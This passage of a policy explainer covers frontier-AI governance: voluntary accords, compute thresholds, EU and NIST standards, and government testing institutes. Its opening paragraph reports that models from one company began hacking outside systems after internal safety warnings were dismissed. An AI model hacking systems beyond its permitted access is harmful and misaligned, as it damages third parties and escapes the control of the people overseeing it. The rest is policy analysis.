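A company can also know about a risk and fail to act on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company knew about the risk but had nobody who could insist that it act. An outside auditor might help, provided it sees such warnings and can report them to somebody other than the board.

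#### "Cooperation gives earlier access"

Britain is the best evidence for this claim. IBTimes UK reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Its testers often see a model before release, while the EU's AI Office, which has far more legal power, could not insist on testing one until August 2026. Developers have less reason to involve lawyers when they expect advice from officials than when they expect a fine.

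The claim is weaker as an argument against legislation. China's officials test public chatbots before launch because the law requires it, so legislation can also produce early access. Britain also has some bargaining power that most countries lack, because developers want the findings of its well-funded institute. A government without such expertise might ask Fernhill for early access and get no reply.

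Another, less obvious drawback of access by consent is that if the testers publish something damaging, Fernhill can make the next model available later, for a shorter time, or not at all. This can influence even testers who aren't timid, because they have to plan for next year. In the US, a company may also depend on the government for contracts and export permits, so the government can put pressure on the company too. But Fernhill, its competitors and the public would know what to expect under a published rule, and neither kind of pressure gives them that.

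#### "The threat of a law keeps companies honest"

Suppose an AI company, Fernhill, has promised to give the government 30 days with its next model before release, and a rival is about to launch. Waiting would cost Fernhill $50 million in lost sales. Ministers have said they will legislate if companies break their promises, and Fernhill thinks a law would cost it $400 million. If breaking the promise raises the chance of a law by 5 percentage points, the expected cost is $20 million, so Fernhill does better by launching early. At 20 points, the expected cost is $80 million, so it does better by waiting. Its reputation with customers and staff would also matter, and for some companies might matter more.

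The figures are invented, but they show that the threat works only if the government notices the broken promise, it can pass a law, and companies dislike the law it would pass.

Secrecy undermines the first condition in the US. Officials would know if Fernhill had withheld a model, but voters and members of Congress might not. Officials who prefer not to regulate would then feel little pressure to respond.

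The second is doubtful in both countries. Britain's Labour government has still not introduced the bill it promised in 2024, so a developer could reasonably discount Narayan's August 2026 warning. Trump signed an accord stating that it might make sense one day to turn its steps into law, but he has otherwise ruled out federal regulation, and on the day he signed it he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Any binding federal rules would probably have to come from Congress. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft released in June, would require large developers to disclose information about their models and undergo outside audits. According to Mondaq, the draft's sponsors had published it for comment without formally introducing it, and a House Democratic commission on AI opposed it in that form.

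Supporters of voluntary rules discuss the third condition least. Several developers have asked for legislation. A company that already pays for testing and audits might welcome a law that makes its rivals pay too, and the federal draft would also suspend state laws on model development. For such a company, the prospect of a federal law is more an incentive than a threat. A developer that has skimped on safety has more to fear from the bill, but it may also be the least likely to sign a voluntary agreement.

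Public opinion could still make the threat more credible. In a Quinnipiac University poll published around the time of the accord, more than seven in ten US voters preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. In an interview for *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. For now, American developers face a more immediate legal threat from the states. If Fernhill includes the accord's audit in the safety framework that California requires it to publish, and then skips the audit, the state's attorney general can seek a fine, even though the federal government cannot enforce the promise.

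## Deciding which models are covered

Frontier models have no single purpose, so governments that want to regulate them must identify them by some other property. Because nobody knows how dangerous a model is until it has been built and tested, governments have used substitutes for danger: the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue, or the model's score on a test of one dangerous ability.

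### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute has generally produced more capable models, and developers know the figure early because they have to reserve the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell companies to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A company may therefore have to notify the Commission months before it has a model to test.

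The EU has two thresholds for training compute. Under the lower one, a model probably counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is the compute typically used to train a model with about a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its draft had set the threshold at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields. The threshold is only a rule of thumb, and a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

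The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The underlying legal test is whether the model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so a provider can try to show that its model is well behind them. The provider cannot use its safeguards to argue for an exemption, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties that apply to such models. Those duties apply while officials consider the provider's argument.

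President Biden's 2023 order used a threshold of 10^26, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois and South Korea's decree use the same figure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would use it too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure of 10^26 in Biden's order arbitrary, and nothing in particular happens to a model at that level, but the choice between 10^26 and the EU's 10^25 affected which models were covered. When *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) compared the two figures, the most advanced models lay between them, so the EU's threshold covered those models and the American one covered only their successors. In the data behind *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by the research group Epoch AI, the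 first model above 10^26 is xAI's Grok-3. It came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Probably no model released while the order was in force had crossed its threshold, though the order may have required reports on training runs in progress.

#### Working out the figure

For many large language models, a simple approximation is enough:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

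A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. The 6 comes from the operations that each parameter needs for each token: about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. Here are three models that Fernhill, the invented developer, might train:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
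| 2 trillion | 20 trillion | 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 billion | 30 trillion | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

The formula assumes a *dense* model, which uses every parameter for every token. A *sparse* model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those active parameters are counted. Suppose Fernhill trains a sparse model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active for each token, on 20 trillion tokens. The correct figure is 6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. Mistakenly using the total number of parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, above both.

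A developer can also calculate the number of operations used in training from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Training Fernhill's 400-billion-parameter model would take about 10,400 chips running for 100 days, if each chip had a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and averaged 40% of it.

The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error. Fernhill could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that really took slightly more than 10^25.

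### Revenue and capability

California adds a test of company size, reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Mondaq reports that the draft Great American AI Act targeted developers above the same figure. Revenue is easy to check but a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and almost no sales could train a model as powerful as Fernhill's and still avoid California's heaviest duties.

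Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses capability instead. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are good enough at cyberattacks to be covered. This test comes closest to measuring what the government is worried about, and it can cover a small model that hacks well even if the model took little compute to train. But officials need a working model and skilled testers to apply it, whereas Fernhill can calculate its compute on paper.

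| Rule | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Above 10^23 FLOP, with language, image or video output (indicative) |
| EU, systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP (a presumption the provider can contest) |
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| California | Above 10^26 FLOP, plus revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP |
| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | A secret score on classified cyber tests |

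### How many models are above each line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. It estimated that only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26, and called its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Both totals must be higher now, since developers have released many more large models.

Even the 2025 count is rough. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so Epoch inferred some of the figures from benchmark scores. When Epoch checked this method against known cases, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that Epoch puts at 1.6 × 10^25 could easily be below the EU's threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* shows. That list would be firmer evidence because it would draw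 on what providers tell the regulator.

Forecasters expect the number of models above the training compute thresholds to rise steeply. Epoch's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10^26 FLOP.

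This is awkward for the EU because the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of its code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. But the number of companies may grow more slowly than the number of models, since the 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers.

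### How the cut-offs fail

#### Smaller models catch up

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that developers can make a model more capable without more compute, by using better data or a better design. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two years. Dangerous abilities also soon spread beyond the leading companies. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability.

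A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of large models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing small models that can do what only the largest could do before. Raising the threshold deals with the first problem but makes the second worse.

Which error matters more depends on what makes a model risky. The EU's definition is relative, so a model can stop being "most advanced" because others overtake it. This is partly reasonable, because once an ability is widely available, another model with it adds less danger, and defenders have had time to prepare. That reasoning applies better to cyberattacks, where defenders can repair the software, than to biological weapons, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better one appears.

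#### Compute is hard to count after pre-training

In pre-training, developers train a model on a huge body of text. They then improve it in other ways, such as rewarding it for solving problems correctly. The EU and California both count the compute used for this later work. The EU also counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data with another model, including any data it throws away. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the generation of publicly available data. Engineers could honestly disagree about whether some of Fernhill's compute counts, and an outsider would struggle to check either answer.

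*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, leaves a bigger gap because the EU does not count the compute used to train the large model. Fernhill could distil its 2-trillion-parameter model into the 30-billion-parameter one, which might inherit many of the same abilities and still be below the 10^25 threshold.

Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it answers. *Reasoning models* work through a problem at length before replying, which makes them better at hard tasks. For this reason, Epoch could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their scores.

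#### Modified models blur responsibility

Suppose a Belgian software firm adapts Fernhill's 400-billion-parameter model. In the Commission's view, the firm normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train the original. If the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of the EU's 10^25 line, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently that large.

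Compute is an especially poor guide here because a firm can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that amount. The firm would then usually have no duties as a model provider. Fernhill would still have those duties, but it might never learn what the firm had done if it had released the model's parameters.

#### Outsiders cannot check a secret test

Fernhill can calculate whether it has passed 10^25 FLOP, and a journalist can roughly estimate it, but neither can do the same for the American cyber score. IAPS, a think tank, noted that the June order does not explain which factors will decide whether a model is covered, and officials have kept the later testing framework secret.

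Secrecy also makes it hard to tell which models are exempt. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. If so, it would miss every Chinese model and any small American model that had caught up with the top ones. Developers need to know whether the government expects to see their models, however crude the tests are. Semafor's columnist thought the secrecy mattered little, because the science of testing is still too young for there to be much to hide.

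Officials could publish the cut-off and keep the test secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that US export controls have worked like this for decades. The government published the encryption strength or processor speed that triggered a review and kept its assessment methods classified. The AI equivalent would be a public compute or capability threshold, with secret tests for the models that meet it. However, a developer could aim to stay just below the published threshold.

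### Remedies

#### Let the regulator add models

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. A panel of independent scientists can alert officials to such a model under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 90*. Fernhill's distilled model could become subject to the heavier duties this way. The company could ask for a reassessment after six months if it had new evidence.

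Officials can designate a model only after they notice it and gather enough evidence to defend their decision. By then thousands of businesses may be using it, or, if it is open-weight, anyone may have a copy. Developers also lose some certainty, because the duties may apply even to a model below the threshold.

#### Move the line

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in 2025 France and Germany pressed the Commission to ease the burden on local companies by raising the 10^25 threshold, which it can do without a new law. Epoch estimates that the two models by the French company Mistral were at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would have exempted both. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about catastrophic risks from AI, also supported a revision.

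LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold. But in April, with tens of models about to pass the threshold, officials still had not committed to changing it, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A power to update the threshold is of little use without a deadline for using it. A study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed regular review periods. California requires a department to recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them. Regular reviews would at least tell developers when the threshold might change, which would help those planning training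 runs a year ahead. They would also give companies regular chances to lobby for a threshold just above their own models.

#### Test the developer

A government could instead decide which companies to regulate, for example by how much they spend on developing AI, and apply its rules to all their advanced models. Fernhill could not then avoid the rules by distilling a model or moving compute from pre-training to a later stage. Regulators would follow perhaps a dozen companies instead of hundreds of models. California partly does this with its revenue test, but the test applies only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold.

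Spending is harder to verify than revenue, and a company could spread it across subsidiaries unless the law counted them together. The rules might also burden a large developer's harmless models while missing a small company that finds a much cheaper way to train a dangerous one. To cover that company, the government would still need the power to designate individual models, and staff who could judge which ones to designate.

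## Writing the technical standards

After a government decides which models its rules cover, companies still need to know what to do, and a duty to "manage risk" gives engineers very little guidance. A technical standard breaks that duty into tasks, each of which leaves a record that an inspector can ask to see.

StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* summarises the steps in prEN 18228, the draft European standard on AI risk management. A provider identifies hazards to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. Fernhill, the invented developer, might list as a hazard that its CV sorter marks down people who have taken career breaks, most of whom are women. It could then require the tool to shortlist women at no less than 90% of the rate for men, test the tool, and retrain it if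 it fails.

An inspector can check whether Fernhill set that limit before running the test and whether it acted on a bad result, but can't check the 90% against a required level. According to the German standards body DIN, the draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Fernhill could follow the same steps with a limit of 70%.

### European harmonised standards

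Since 1985, the EU has regulated products by setting essential requirements in law and leaving private standards bodies to work out the technical detail. For the AI Act, the European Commission formally asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards. Their members are national organisations such as DIN, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Each draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, and then normally to a formal vote of the national members. If the Commission finds that the finished standard reflects the Act, it cites the standard in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only after that citation.

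Only EN 18286, the standard on quality management, has completed all these steps. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Fernhill would have to write down, for example, who approves a new version of the CV sorter and which tests must come first. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption covers Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. It does not cover the requirements on data, accuracy or human oversight, so Fernhill would still have to prove that its training data are good enough, even if it followed EN 18286 in full.

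The other main standards were still drafts. The table draws on a July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, and on later notices from DIN (2026) and iTeh Standards' catalogue pages for *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

| Subject | Standard | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
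| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public comment in Germany closed on 11 November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Sent to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and -3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias and datasets | prEN 18283 and 18284 | In development in July 2026 |

#### Why the standards are late

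The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A presentation published by the Council of the EU shows that a new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026. The committee missed the new deadline too for most of the standards.

The committee had begun work more than a year before the Act was final, so the law changed while the experts were writing. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the officials had found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. The committee also could not simply adopt the existing international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission had judged it unsuitable for Article 17.

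In October 2025 the standards bodies took emergency measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but the standards bodies may publish a standard with a flaw that someone found during the enquiry.

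The EU used the missing standards to justify postponing its rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, TRT World reported. The schedule is still tight. EN 18286 took three months to get from adoption to citation, so the risk management standard is unlikely to give anyone a presumption of conformity before 2027. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards fail, but in February 2026 it was not planning to do so and said it might issue guidance instead.

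### The EU's code of practice

None of these standards covers frontier models as such, because the Commission's request dealt only with high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Act provides for a code of practice that companies can use until harmonised standards exist. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part. The experts published three drafts for comment and the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

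The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter supplies a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains what a copyright policy should contain, including that a developer's web crawlers must respect websites' instructions not to copy them. Both are for all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Its ten commitments amount to a procedure that Fernhill would follow for each frontier model:

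1. Write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office.
2. Identify the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. Analyse each risk, including by testing the model.
4. Compare the results with risk levels defined in advance, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.
5. Add safeguards against misuse and protect the model from theft.
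6. Send the AI Office a report on the model, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. Track and report serious incidents, and keep records.

The remaining commitment concerns who does all this. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by the European Commission, explains that a company must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. At Fernhill, a board committee might oversee cyber risk, a senior manager own it, a specialist team monitor it, and internal auditors check the others' work. The company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An inspector can check whether Fernhill has named someone for each role much more easily than whether its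 culture is healthy. The study recommends ways to put all three measures into practice and includes a detailed checklist for the four roles.

#### Who signed, and what signing changes

The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, included about two dozen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, particularly the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

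Meta refused to sign the code but still has to meet the Act's duties, and it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods of doing so are adequate. For signatories, the AI Office mainly checks whether they are following the code. Companies that did not sign can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also count a signatory's commitments in its favour when setting a fine.

The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard because it does not create a presumption of conformity. It may also omit things the Act requires. The Ombudsman has been looking into possible gaps, including on the reporting of energy consumption, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. If there are any, a company that has followed the code in good faith may still need to do more to comply with the Act.

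### Voluntary standards: NIST and ISO

The best-known American standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, published in January 2023. It divides managing AI risk into four functions. A company *governs* by setting policies and deciding who is responsible, and *maps* by working out where a system will operate and whom it might harm. It then *measures* the risks by testing and tracking them, and *manages* them by deciding which to deal with first and how. For the CV sorter, Fernhill could put a named manager in charge, list the groups of applicants the tool might disadvantage, compare their shortlisting rates, and stop using the tool for jobs where it does badly.

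The framework can be applied to almost any AI system because it includes little detail about specific types. NIST added detail in July 2024 with a profile for generative AI, which lists twelve risks and more than 200 suggested actions. A year later, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST can revise its guidance much faster than JTC 21 can finish a standard, but a new administration can also change which risks the guidance covers.

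ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 by two international standards bodies, describes a management system for AI that includes policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and regular improvement. Unlike NIST's framework, it is designed for certification, so an outside auditor can examine Fernhill and issue a certificate. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. The certificate covers how Fernhill runs its AI work and does not show that any particular model is safe.

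The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet Article 17, citing its different understanding of "risk" and different overall objectives. ISO's management standards are largely about risks to an organisation's own goals. If a company's CV sorter is biased, a lawsuit is a risk to the company, but an unfair rejection that nobody discovers harms only the applicant. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on people, but the AI Act is mainly about those effects.

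NIST also houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses more on the most advanced models. Under its earlier name, the center drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and in January 2026 it asked for advice on how to secure AI agents. According to National Law Review, it has also made voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate models for risks involving cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons. Such testing could eventually produce an agreed method of measuring a particular danger, which the general frameworks lack.

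#### How a voluntary standard gains force

Legislators can attach a legal benefit to a voluntary standard. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. California's SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to describe how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards. If Fernhill's framework says that it tests models as NIST recommends, the state can enforce that promise like the rest of the framework.

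Contracts can have a similar effect. According to National Law Review, companies and public bodies increasingly use the NIST framework as a baseline in procurement and contracting. A bank that buys Fernhill's CV sorter could demand an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and reserve the right to cancel if Fernhill loses it. That would give Fernhill a stronger reason to satisfy the auditor than any government had. Australia's voluntary standard of 2024 drew on both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company that had adopted either for a customer had already done part of the work of meeting the Australian standard.

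Courts may also refer to a standard when nobody has promised to follow it. In a negligence case, a judge can treat a widely used standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about crushed rock under an Irish building, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it.

### One requirement under each route

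Suppose Fernhill wants to know whether its next frontier model could carry out a serious cyberattack.

The harmonised standards will not help test whether a model can break into a bank. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, supports the Act's requirement that high-risk systems resist attack, so it might help Fernhill stop a hacker from tampering with the CV sorter's rankings.

The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission names "cyber offence" among the systemic risks, so the code of practice requires Fernhill to examine this risk. Fernhill must describe how an attack might happen and test the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art. Its testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, giving it the kind of tools and help that real attackers could supply. Fernhill must normally also bring in independent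 evaluators, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

These details can change whether a model needs extra safeguards. Suppose the model completes 12 of 40 simulated break-ins when testers give it a simple prompt, and 26 when they add hacking software and allow several attempts. Fernhill's framework requires extra safeguards above 20. The code would require Fernhill to use the second result, so it could not release the model without those safeguards. The code leaves the choice of threshold to Fernhill, which explains it to the AI Office.

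A company following NIST's framework would map possible misuse, measure it and manage it. NIST's generative AI profile lists easier cyberattacks as a risk and recommends adversarial testing. But Fernhill could record the score of 12 and still reasonably say it had followed the framework. ISO/IEC 42001 is even less specific, because whether Fernhill tests for hacking at all depends on the results of its own risk assessment.

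| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice | NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for hacking ability | Not covered | Required of signatories | Recommended by NIST; up to the company under ISO |
| Quality of the test | Not covered | State of the art, with realistic attackers' tools | The company decides |
| Level that triggers safeguards | Not covered | The company sets it in advance and justifies it | The company decides |
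| Who can check | Not covered | AI Office | Certifiers, or customers with a contractual right |

The code is the most precise of the three about how to test, but it has less legal effect than the other European route. None of the three defines an unacceptable level of hacking ability.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of the EU's AI standards. It asked for the names of the experts' employers, the clients of any consultants, and the minutes of meetings. The Commission replied that it did not have the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person, and CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended meetings.

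In the Commission's defence, writing a usable specification requires people who have built AI systems, and the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude anyone from a company that sells such systems. The Commission also pointed to a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is only weak evidence against the complaint, because an independent expert could be a consultant with technology companies as clients, and a company that can pay someone to attend every meeting may have more influence than several volunteers who can't attend them all.

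Other interests are also represented. A body representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads one on inclusiveness. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, though these sums cover all their work on standards, from toys to lifts. The Commission found in its own evaluation that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

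Better access to documents would let outsiders judge for themselves. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required the disclosure of harmonised standards, Euronews (2024) reported. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only after a standard is cited, because a draft has no legal effect, but by then it is too late to influence the text. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), written to help more people take part, has to refer readers to their national standards bodies for details because ongoing projects are confidential. The public enquiry gives people access to the drafts but not to the arguments that shaped them.

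European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not decided whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The committee could publish affiliations without excluding any engineers. The experts who drafted the code of practice worked under their own names and released successive drafts, and they still finished long before JTC 21 completed its first harmonised standard.

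### Can a process standard show that a model is safe?

EN 18286, prEN 18228, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework are all mainly process standards. They describe how a company should work, not what its product must achieve, so Fernhill could keep excellent records and still have a dangerous model. In a crash test, by contrast, a car that crushes the dummy fails however well the manufacturer kept its records.

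The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards favours tests that others can reproduce, and requirements for a product's design and properties over requirements for the company behind it. An AI quality management standard must set requirements for the company, because that is what Article 17 regulates. But a risk management standard could go further than prEN 18228 does, for example by setting a maximum difference in error rates between groups of job applicants.

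A good argument for using process standards for frontier models is that nobody yet has a safety test for them comparable to a crash test for cars. A fixed set of hacking tasks would soon be too easy, and developers could train models to pass it. China's rules for chatbots show that a government can set exact pass marks, but those measure what a chatbot says, not whether it can help someone make a weapon. Requiring developers to look for dangerous capabilities, even in vague terms, could be better than requiring them to pass a precise test that measures something else.

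Process requirements also produce evidence. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, says that an outside assessment of a quality management system covers its documents, the procedures for keeping it effective and any proposed changes, and continues after approval. If Fernhill must record its limits, tests and decisions as it goes, an investigator can later see that the company knew the model had completed 26 break-ins and released it without the safeguards. Without those records, Fernhill could deny knowing about the break-ins.

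This reply is weaker for hiring tools, where researchers have measured bias for decades and regulators could set a limit. But setting a limit on bias, or on the chance of a catastrophe, is a political choice as much as a technical one. If JTC 21 wrote such limits into a standard, a private committee with an undisclosed membership would decide how much unfairness or danger the public must accept. Without them, Fernhill would make that decision. A legislature or regulator could set the limits itself and leave the committee to specify how to measure bias and risk.

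## Setting up an institute and testing models

The EU's code of practice and the voluntary frameworks both leave developers to assess how dangerous their own models are. Several governments have set up bodies to do some of this testing too. Britain created the first because, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, developers' own safety research follows no common standard and some tests need secret knowledge that only governments have. For example, a company can't check its model's advice on nerve agents against classified research.

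Nearly all of these bodies can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but its powers are aimed at models already on the European market.

### Who can test, and with what resources

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a British government department, according to its website, and no statute sets out its job. Ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025 to emphasise crime and national security. The new name did not mean that the institute would stop studying loss of control over AI, since Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote in a letter to Parliament that year that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

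It is also the best-funded of the institutes. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The British budget would therefore be roughly $80 million. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with attracting top technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector.

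The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The name changed again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

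Besides testing American models by agreement, the centre assesses foreign ones. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre should also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This fits awkwardly with testing, because the centre has to judge companies' models while defending their interests abroad. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the centre's funding precarious, though it praises the rigour of the centre's evaluations and notes that members of both parties have introduced bills to establish the centre in statute.

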